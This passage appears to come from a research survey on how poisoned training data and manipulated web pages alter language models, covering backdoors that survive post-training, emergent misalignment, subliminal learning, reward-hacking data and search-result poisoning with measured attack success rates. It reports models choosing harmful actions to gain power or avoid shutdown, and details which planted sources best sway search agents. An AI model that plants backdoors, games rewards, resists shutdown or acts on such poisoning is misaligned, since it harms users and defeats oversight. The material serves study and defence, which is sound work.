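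Here g is the slope of the poison loss minus the slope of the clean loss, both taken at θ(0). The clean slope is zero there, so g points in the direction in which the poison loss rises fastest. The minus sign means the parameters move the opposite way, towards predicting the poison better. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the clean loss curves in each direction. Its inverse, H⁻¹, is large in directions where the clean loss is nearly flat, so the same amount of poison moves a model furthest in the directions that the clean text constrains least.

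A model with a single parameter makes this concrete. Suppose θ is the dose of a drug in milligrams, every clean document gives 10 and every poisoned one gives 100, and the loss is half the squared error. Then H is 1 and g is −90, so the learned dose is 10 + 90ε. A poison rate of 0.1% gives 10.09 mg and a rate of 1% gives 10.9 mg. (A real language model doesn't average numbers in this way. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, and the poison raises the probability of the wrong one.)

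The damage to the model's overall quality is a different quantity. If R is the error on clean test text and θ(0) is also the best point for that text, then R is flat at θ(0), and a small step in any direction raises it only slightly:

R(θ(ε)) − R(θ(0)) ≈ ½ ε² gᵀ H⁻¹ G H⁻¹ g

G is the curvature of R, and gᵀ is g written as a row so that the product is a single number. In the dose example, raising the poison rate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, increases the extra error a hundredfold, from about 0.004 to about 0.4.

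A particular answer doesn't usually have this protection. The probability of one planted claim changes in proportion to ε, while general quality falls with ε², so when ε is small, the claim can become more likely with almost no loss of quality elsewhere. This may partly explain why the corrupted medical models did so well on standard tests, although a test with no questions on the poisoned topics would miss the problem anyway.

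### Damage that doesn't follow the square

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, checked the prediction about general quality. They trained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text with gibberish or French translations mixed in, at higher poison rates than studies of backdoors normally use. For each poisoned model they trained a clean twin with the same design and training schedule, then compared the two on clean text. If Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, they found

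Δ ≈ C ε^a

where C is a constant and a is not a whole number. Both C and a drifted during training, and at the end of the planned schedule both were higher in larger models.

The exponent matters most when someone extrapolates to low poison rates. Cutting the poison by a factor of 1,000 reduces the damage a millionfold if a = 2, but only 10,000-fold if a = 4/3. An estimate based on the square law could therefore greatly understate the damage from a trace of pollution.

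Halder and colleagues proved that a smooth theory of the kind above can only produce whole-number powers, so a different mechanism must be involved. They propose that it comes from rare examples. A model learns common patterns early and rare ones late, and because training stops at some point, part of what the rare examples could teach is never learned. Longer training picks up more of it but also gives the poison more influence. Suppose the error left on clean text falls with training time T as T^(−β), and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ. When the two effects balance, the exponent is

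a = 2β / (β + γ)

If β is twice γ, for example, a is 4/3. The explanation requires the loss to be almost flat in a great many directions, and the researchers found numerical signs of this in a model with 168 million parameters. But the link to real language models still depends on assumptions, including that the training runs ended at about the time the two effects balance. The exponent could also change at poison rates below the ones they tested.

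They also solved exactly a simplified model in which each training example carries information about only one parameter. When every parameter has plenty of clean examples, those examples dilute the poison, and in one case they worked out, the damage is proportional to ε. If each parameter has only a handful, a single poisoned example can outweigh them, and the damage in the same case is proportional to the square root of ε, so cutting the poison a hundredfold reduces the damage only tenfold. The case with few clean examples is a mathematical version of a data void, where false text has little competition.

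### When a count matters and when a share does

In the formula for the parameter shift, the amount of poison enters only as a rate, ε. If the number of poisoned documents stays at 250 while the clean data grows twentyfold, ε falls to a twentieth, and the shift should too. Souly and colleagues saw no such decline. The likely reason is that the formula holds only if clean text constrains the model in every direction, and clean text contains nothing about what should follow a made-up trigger. In that direction H is close to zero, H⁻¹ is very large, and the approximation fails. The team also suggests that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset some of the dilution.

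A toy model shows the difference. Suppose a model kept a simple tally for every context, and the probability of a planted answer was

n / (n + m)

where n is the number of planted documents about that context and m the number of clean ones. For a trigger that nobody else uses, m is zero however large the training set becomes. All that matters is whether n is high enough for the model to learn the association at all, which in the gibberish experiments happened somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. For a claim about a well-known drug, m grows with the collection. Against 250 accurate documents, 250 false ones make up half of the evidence. Against 24,750, they make up 1%, and to keep their influence they would have to multiply as fast as the accurate ones. The right measure is then a share, but a share of the text on that subject rather than of the whole training set.

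The brand experiments fall in between. Graf and colleagues used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so a poison rate of 0.001% meant about 26,000 planted tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. At that same rate, the shift rose from 3.0 points for the smallest model to 11.2 for the largest. Roughly equal token counts also gave similar shifts when the rates differed tenfold. About 260,000 planted tokens moved the 65-million-parameter model by 9.5 points at a rate of 0.01%, and about 284,000 moved the 709-million-parameter model by 11.1 points at 0.001%. Above a few million planted tokens, the shift levelled off near 20 points.

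Before instruction tuning, the count predicted the shift in brand preference better than the share did. That makes sense if few web pages compare Boeing directly with Airbus as the test items do, because m is then small. But bigger models were trained on more planted tokens at every rate, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the count from that of model size.

For a model trained on as much text as Olmo 3, a rate of 0.001% would be 59 million tokens, or about 35,000 documents of the length used in the gibberish experiments. That is about 140 times as many as the 250 an attacker would need if a fixed number of documents were enough. A value that runs through many subjects is probably like the well-covered drug, since so much ordinary text bears on it. However, these studies didn't measure this directly, and post-training can change values with far less text than pretraining uses.

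### What later training removes

Most people only use a model after post-training, so an effect that disappears at that stage does little harm. "Sleeper Agents" (Hubinger et al., 2024) reported that safety training on clean data may fail to remove a backdoor. The researchers had planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which left open whether text from the web could plant backdoors that also survive safety training.

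In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then trained them on clean example conversations and preferences. Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after this later training: producing gibberish after a trigger, repeating private instructions after a trigger, and favouring planted claims without any trigger. One of the final models answered that Texas is smaller than California. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. The fourth attack was meant to make models comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Safety training appeared to overwrite it, contrary to what Hubinger and colleagues had found.

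The planted claims in this study included product comparisons, so its findings seem to conflict with those of Graf and colleagues, whose larger models lost nearly all of their bias. The two teams tuned their models on different example conversations, and only Zhang and colleagues added preference training, so their results may differ because of the training. There isn't yet enough evidence to say how much of a planted belief a typical commercial model would keep.

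*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) offers a simple account of what decides the outcome. Clean training changes the parameters in small steps, each one going down the slope of the clean loss. Write G_clean for that slope, G_backdoor for the slope of the error on the backdoor behaviour, and η for the step size. After one step, the error on the backdoor behaviour is approximately

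L_backdoor(new) ≈ L_backdoor(old) − η (G_clean · G_backdoor)

If the two slopes point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the error rises, and the backdoor fades. If they are unrelated, the product is near zero and clean training barely affects the backdoor. If they point in the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor that the model has learned thoroughly also takes more steps to weaken.

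This fits much of the evidence. Safety training consists largely of refusals, the opposite of complying with harmful requests, and in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) clean preference training likewise deactivated a backdoor that replaced refusals with harmful answers. Ordinary conversations don't contain a rare trigger, so a gibberish backdoor can persist through training on them. A backdoor can also erode slowly when the clean data is ordinary web text. The switch from English to German weakened gradually over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the data.

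Some newer results are more worrying. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to train them into agents that could run commands on a computer. The strongest version of the backdoor survived training on example conversations, preference training and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful attempts). In the finished 4-billion-parameter agent, it produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest agent. The backdoor barely showed until post-training, when learning the conversation format brought it out.

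This backdoor persisted more in larger models, whereas the brand preferences became easier to remove as models grew. A plausible reason is that tuning on conversations affects how a model answers ordinary questions, including questions about companies, but does not push it to change what it does after a trigger. The backdoor lasted much better when the planted documents stated the link between trigger and command as a fact than when they demonstrated it in sample conversations. With 2,500 planted documents, ten times what the gibberish backdoor needed, a weaker form of the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. This supports the suspicion that complex behaviour takes more text, but it comes from a single training run.

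Later training can amplify a backdoor it was expected to remove. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a tendency to forward questions to an attacker's outside server. Before reinforcement learning, two models did this in at most 0.2% of cases. The reward data contained no poison, but the training rewarded correct answers and the server returned them. After training, the models forwarded 40% to 98% of questions like those in training and 13% to 30% of unfamiliar ones. The same training did not amplify a weaker backdoor planted at a lower poison rate.

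They also had the server add a product recommendation to its answers. Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation during training, and the share of its answers about 3D printers that mentioned the promoted brand rose from 7% to 68%, even when it answered without the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement and didn't pick up the preference, but kept sending questions to the server.

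## How narrow training data changes a model's values

The advertisement that Qwen3-8B picked up changed its answers about 3D printers, but other training data affects answers on subjects that the data never mentions. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it briefly on extra examples of one task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that this can also change the model's answers outside that task, which developers would not normally expect. Their examples contained only computer code, but the resulting model gave harmful answers about money, medicine and politics.

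### Emergent misalignment

Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws the users hadn't asked for and weren't told about. On unrelated questions, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or suggested violence as a way to get money quickly. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of flawed examples is called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that, in the original experiment, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of answers to 48 questions fixed in advance.

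In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the flawed code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. It therefore seems to have depended more on what the code implied about the assistant's intentions than on the code itself.

The code contains no claims about money or medicine, so the bad advice on those subjects probably doesn't come from a false belief. The model seems to give less weight to people's safety, which is a change in values as far as anyone can judge from its output.

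Narrow training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the subjects made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

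The same happened with reinforcement learning, where the training data contained no wrong answers to copy. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on other subjects too.

All of these datasets were deliberately incorrect. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on natural, human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment depended on the share of incorrect ones. So a few careless answers about the herbal capsule are unlikely to change an assistant's values.

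### Judges, low rates and model size

Misalignment rates depend heavily on how researchers score the answers. Another language model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how well it fits the conduct developers want) and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judge models and slightly different rules for scores exactly on the threshold. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

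Fine-tuning a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on odd but harmless data also led to some misalignment. The misalignment rate was 5.9% after training on examples of unpopular tastes in things like music, and 4.5% after training on examples about excrement. A rate of 5% or 6% is therefore weak evidence that flawed examples changed a model's values, because unusual examples of any kind may have a similar effect.

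Some misalignment rates are much too high for this explanation. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0.0% to 40.7%.

In the same 2026 paper, the model's average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, so a slightly different threshold would hardly change the conclusion. The model has 70 billion parameters, far more than the models in most of these experiments.

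The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, with 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. If r₀ is the rate of a bad behaviour before training and r₁ the rate afterwards, their measure is

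Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5 because it is half the largest possible rise, from 20% to 100%. Model averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Model size made no clear difference, with Llama-3.3-70B averaging 0.306 and Gemma-3-4B 0.217. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the results.

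Ministral, the most affected model, also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the training method applied to only part of its unusual design. Still, the two newest models in the comparison were the least affected. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate can also behave differently. Among pairs with identical rates on the original eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Deception accounted for most of the largest gaps.

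### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that a broad change is the simplest fit to the training data. Suppose a model computes how harmful its answer will be as

y = w_general + w_medical · x

where x is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. Every training example is a harmful answer to a medical question, so training requires only that the two weights add up to 1. If training also favours small changes, it will minimise the sum of their squares, which makes each weight ½. On questions about cars or money, the model then computes y = ½, although no example asked for harmful answers there.

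In a real model, the general change may be even easier to learn. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes a shift towards a general "evil" direction as more efficient, because it lowers the training error faster than learning the narrow behaviour does. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for a narrow alternative. They found no strong case of a model that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This supports the explanation, though a narrow solution could exist that their schedules didn't reach.

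The other main explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of writers and fictional characters, and post-training then selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Flawed examples are more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character, so training on them shifts the model towards that character on every subject. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) treats character as a hidden variable that controls behaviour across tasks. This view explains why the security-course requests made such a difference, since a teacher who supplies flawed code on request isn't malicious.

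Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

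Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text connected with them. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains and domination. Models may therefore learn from ordinary fiction the character that flawed examples later bring out.

Nadaf ran a stricter test on one 14-billion-parameter model. He identified a small set of persona directions in the original model, then blocked them throughout fine-tuning. The misalignment rate fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the test doesn't show that blocking can prevent the broad misalignment without also preventing the narrow behaviour.

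In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence against a wholesale change of character. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each one lay from the training data in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, more distant prompts drew less harmful answers. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. They chose the best layer for each combination and apparently averaged prompts in groups, which makes the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts. When they told a model to play an evil character, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were.

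The same content also produced about half as much misalignment when written as code as when written as advice, and this held in both directions of comparison. In one model, the internal direction associated with bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one associated with insecure code.

The two explanations are partly compatible. A ready-made character could be what makes the broad change easy to learn, and the distance results suggest that training shifts the model towards that character by degrees, most strongly on prompts that resemble the training data. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adds that fine-tuning may blur the model's distinctions between characters. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the explanations rest on different models and datasets.

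### Harmless facts that imply a character

If a model learns from what its examples imply about the writer, harmless examples can change its behavior too. In a later study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). The model began answering unrelated questions as if it lived in the 19th century.

Bayes' rule shows how such facts add up. Let r be how many times more likely an old bird name is from a 19th-century writer than from a modern one. After n independent names,

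odds afterwards = odds before × rⁿ

If the odds of a 19th-century writer start at one to a million and each name multiplies them by r = 10, six names make the odds even. Eight names make them 100 to 1. A language model doesn't do this calculation, and bird names from a single book aren't independent, but the example shows why nobody would notice the problem by reading one name at a time.

A model that adopts a persona takes on its values as well as its factual beliefs. Follow-up tests of this persona include questions about how many states the US has and how men and women should divide work. If the assistant expresses 19th-century views on dividing work, it has learned them from data that contains no opinions.

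Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the original study found a much weaker effect in an open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. This may mean that more capable models draw more from such hints, but two or three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that contains no meaningful hint of it. Cloud and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked for its favourite animal. The effect required the teacher and the student to have the same starting weights.

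A short calculation suggests why. Suppose the teacher differs from the shared starting weights by a small change δ. Its outputs on number prompts then differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J is a table that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights. One training step of size η, taken to reduce the squared difference, moves the student by ηJᵀJδ. Multiplying this by δ shows how far the step goes in the teacher's direction:

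δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so imitating the numbers can only move the student towards the teacher, including whatever part of δ causes the preference for cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. When the trait comes from an instruction rather than from changed weights, the argument applies only if the instruction acts like a small shift inside the model.

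Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In their experiments, traits passed on best with add-ons of a certain size and not at all when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on context. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about preferences when the test used the same opening instruction as the training, and in 12.9% when the test had no instruction. The rate before training was 8.9%.

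Clarke and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA. When they trained all of a student's weights in their own number experiment, the student learned the trait in all nine runs but later lost it in six. The effect is therefore not purely a product of LoRA, though it seems unstable. Because the two models must share starting weights, it also mostly concerns developers who train a model on text from a closely related one.

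### Text about AI in pretraining

Most chatbots answer in the role of an AI assistant, and pretraining data includes a lot of text about how AIs behave, much of it about machines that deceive or attack people. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested in *Alignment Pretraining* whether models learn to behave as this text describes. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

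The test put each model in the role of an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of which was harmful but would help it gain power or avoid shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any post-training.

| Pretraining text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
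| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% may partly reflect training aimed at these scenarios, because the team had generated thousands of documents for each one. The new scenarios are a fairer test, and the rate fell just as sharply on them, from 40% to 6%. Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. A model that has never read about an AI facing such a choice has no example to follow, whereas many of the added documents described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it.

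The difference lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the harmful action 34% of the time, while the model with the positive documents did so 9% of the time. The added documents lowered scores on tests of ability by up to 4 percentage points.

Negative documents had a weaker and less consistent effect. They made no difference in the new scenarios, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. But when Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

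This is one way a belief can become a value. The documents describe what AIs do, and the model then makes the choices it has learned to predict an AI would make. But the evidence comes from asking small models two-option questions, and choosing an answer is very different from carrying out a plan. The documents also made up 1% of all tokens, a thousand times the lowest rate in the brand experiments by Graf and colleagues. The positive documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when the team later fine-tuned the models on harmful data.

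### Clean data that hides or strengthens pollution

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that good examples may only limit where the misalignment appears.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip. In another test, 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was helpful conversation. The misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on ordinary questions but reached 22.3% when the prompt included an instruction to answer in the format of the code examples. Some misalignment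 still appeared with that instruction even when the researchers trained the model on the code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations.

The equation with two weights predicts that safe answers on other subjects will force w_general down to 0, and that w_medical will rise to 1 to compensate. The harmful behaviour then disappears from most tests but becomes stronger on the one subject the flawed examples covered.

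In those experiments, the flawed data was harmful on its own. Clarke and colleagues studied poisoned data that has little or no effect until someone adds clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose supporters believe diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

The main experiment builds on subliminal learning. Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that Qwen3-8B had written without the instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. With these lists added, the student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise, even though no training example contained a German word.

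Longer training doesn't explain the result. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps produced no German answers, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4.0%. The effect disappeared when the team removed the names from all the prompts. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and was zero when all or none of them were.

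Three other experiments showed the same pattern. In one, the researchers paired 600 old bird names with the name Michael and added 20,000 current bird names paired with James and Alice. In another, a small image classifier trained on handwritten digits, some of which were poisoned with a white patch and the wrong label, 7.

The remaining experiment concerned reward hacking, in which a model games the test used to grade it instead of doing the task well. Developers sometimes train on examples of reward hacking paired with an instruction that openly asks for it, hoping the model will link the hacking to the instruction and behave well when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues used 970 training examples. In the mixed version, 194 were reward hacks with such an instruction and 776 were honest answers with an ordinary one.

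| What the test measures | Poisoned data only | With clean data | With clean data, no trigger in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% | 0% |
| Answers in a 19th-century persona | 8.1% | 71.9% | 6.1% or less |
| Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% | 4.5% |
| Other digits labelled as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% | 0.3% or less |

The language figures are for Qwen3-8B. Only the misalignment experiment directly concerns values, and its effect is the smallest. The untrained model's rate was 4.3%, and the researchers report each run at its worst point in training, which raises the rates slightly. But the answers also became more extreme. In one, the model told a worried relative that a child who might have swallowed a button battery would be fine.

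The judge labelled too many answers as 19th-century in the bird experiment. A person checked 220 answers with that label from a second model, Gemma-3-4b-it, and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. A stricter reader accepted about half as many in a smaller sample. The true rate could therefore be well under half of the reported 71.9%. The contrast between names still holds, because the old-fashioned fragments also appeared only in answers to Michael.

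Clean data has this effect only if it resembles the poisoned data. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions produced no German. In the misalignment experiment, general instructions raised the rate to 9.7%, and maths problems left it at 6.0%. The number of poisoned examples also matters. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, however, clean data made little difference in either direction.

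The researchers built all these datasets themselves and fine-tuned only two small language models, almost always with LoRA. They suggest a similar contrast could arise by accident if a developer trains one model on the outputs of several specialised models, one of which has an unwanted trait. A batch of data that looks harmless when tested alone may be harmful in the full mixture.

### A regression model of the effect

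Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a way of fitting data that penalises large weights. Each poisoned example has a trait score of 1 and each clean example a score of 0. The model has a task weight t for every number prompt and a trigger weight g for any prompt containing the name Michael. It predicts t + g for a poisoned example, t for a clean one, and g for an ordinary chat message that mentions Michael. The student's behaviour in conversation therefore depends on g.

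The poisoned examples alone can't separate the two weights, because the task and the name always occur together. With many such examples, t + g must be close to 1, and the penalty decides how to divide it. The researchers assume that the penalty on the task weight is much smaller, since a network represents the type of task far more strongly than a single name. Take penalties of 1 and 9 as an illustration. The model then minimises

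t² + 9g², with t + g = 1

The solution is t = 0.9 and g = 0.1. The student has linked German almost entirely to number lists, so a chat message from Michael hardly affects it.

Now add 80 clean examples. Each has the task without the trait, so predicting t for it adds an error of t². The model now minimises

81t² + 9g², with t + g = 1

and the weights reverse to t = 0.1 and g = 0.9. The clean examples have shown that number lists don't go with German, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Eight clean examples would have given 0.5 each.

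The general formula also covers small numbers of poisoned examples and clean data that matches them imperfectly:

g = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, a and c are the penalties on the task and the trigger (1 and 9 above), and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. If q is 0, clean data has no effect and g stays at 0.1 or below, much as general instructions failed to bring out German. With only nine poisoned examples, no amount of clean data can raise g above 0.5, which fits the finding that the student needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

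Activation measurements in two students agree with this account. The researchers found the direction in which an instruction to speak German shifts the original model's activations. In the student trained only on poisoned lists, activations moved a short way in that direction on all chat prompts. In the student trained on the mixture, they moved far in that direction on prompts with Michael and hardly at all on other prompts.

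The formula fails in some cases. It implies that poisoned examples alone can never teach the trait, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned to answer Michael in German from about 50,000 poisoned examples and no clean data. It also implies that more examples of both kinds strengthen the effect, but in a version of the number experiment with a misaligned teacher, the misalignment rate was 70% with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean lists and only 26% with 150,000 of each.

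## How manipulated sources change answers built on search

The student model that learned to answer Michael in German needed about 500 poisoned training examples. An assistant that searches the web can give a false answer after reading a single planted page, with no change to its weights. This happens only if the search returns the page, the model uses its content, and the final answer endorses the false claim, presenting it as something the user can rely on.

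### Retrieved, used and endorsed

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) began this line of research with *PoisonedRAG*, which studied systems that search a fixed database. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering from fetched documents. A program called a retriever converts the question and every stored text into lists of numbers, then returns the few texts whose numbers are closest to the question's. A planted text has to be close enough for the retriever to return it and also lead the model to the attacker's answer. These requirements can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question is very close to it but contains no answer.

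A model gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset after the attacker planted five texts per question in a database of about 2.7 million. The models in the study included GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

For a short factual question, using a planted text and endorsing it are almost the same thing, since the model either gives the false answer or doesn't. Recommendations and long reports leave more room between the two. The chance that an attack succeeds is then a product of three probabilities, in which the bar means "given that":

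P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(used | retrieved) × P(endorsed | used)

If each of them were 50%, one attempt in eight would succeed.

Retrieval fails when a search engine hasn't indexed the manipulated page or ranks it too low, or when an agent words its searches differently from what the attacker expected. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording matters by adding five planted documents for each question to a collection of 5,183. When those documents repeated the whole question, at least one always reached the top ten results. When they contained two randomly chosen keywords from a long question, about a fifth of its keywords, one reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions. A page on the open web competes with far more documents.

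A manipulated page may have no effect even if the search returns it. The software around the model may cut off a long page before the planted passage, or pass on only the passages that look most relevant. The model may also answer from its training instead of the page.

The model may also not endorse the claim, and instead report it with a warning, or check it and drop it. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded this step in more detail in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, which tests ten agents that search and open pages over several rounds. They noted whether each agent saw a fake brand, treated it as a candidate along the way, looked for independent evidence, and still recommended it at the end. An agent that accepts a fake brand, checks it and then leaves it out has recovered. It gives the user the same answer as an agent that never believed the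 page, but the record distinguishes the two. Some models notice a contradiction and repeat the claim anyway.

### Why agreement persuades a model

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison of models. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology that invite the model to recommend a product or service. Each of 13 models answered every question once with ordinary search results and six times with different kinds of planted ones, for a total of 308 cases per model. The planted results replaced real ones in a saved list of ten, so retrieval was practically guaranteed. An attack succeeded if the final answer recommended the attacker's product.

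Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended it. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8% of the attacked cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4%, the highest rate. Cheaper models tended to do worse than larger models from the same developer. The rate was 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 20.1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash against 9.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Users who choose a cheaper version may therefore get less protection without knowing it. The study dates from June 2026 and newer models have appeared since, so the ranking is probably out of date, though the differences between kinds of attack may well last longer.

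| What the planted results contained | Average success over 13 models | Highest for any model |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the model | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search summary above a neutral page | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| One page that seemed to come from an institution | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three different sources that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
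| Three different sources that cited one another | 37.2% | 75.0% |

Hidden instructions hardly ever worked. Developers train models to ignore commands in web pages, but the most effective attacks used false evidence, which contains no commands, and left the model to draw the conclusion itself.

To find out why several sources were so persuasive, Chen and colleagues varied their number in tests on Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three distinct sources that seemed to agree. It stayed roughly flat when they repeated a single institutional source instead, so the amount of planted text doesn't explain the increase. The position of the planted results in the list also made no significant difference. These follow-up tests covered only this model, the most vulnerable of the 13.

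Trusting a claim because several sources agree on it is reasonable if the sources are independent. Suppose the odds that a claim is true start at one to nine, and each source is three times as likely to make the claim if it is true than if it is false. Three independent sources multiply the odds by 3³, or 27, which raises them to three to one, a probability of 75%. If one company's marketing department wrote all three, they count as a single source, and a model that treats them as independent will estimate 75% when the odds are only one to three, or 25%.

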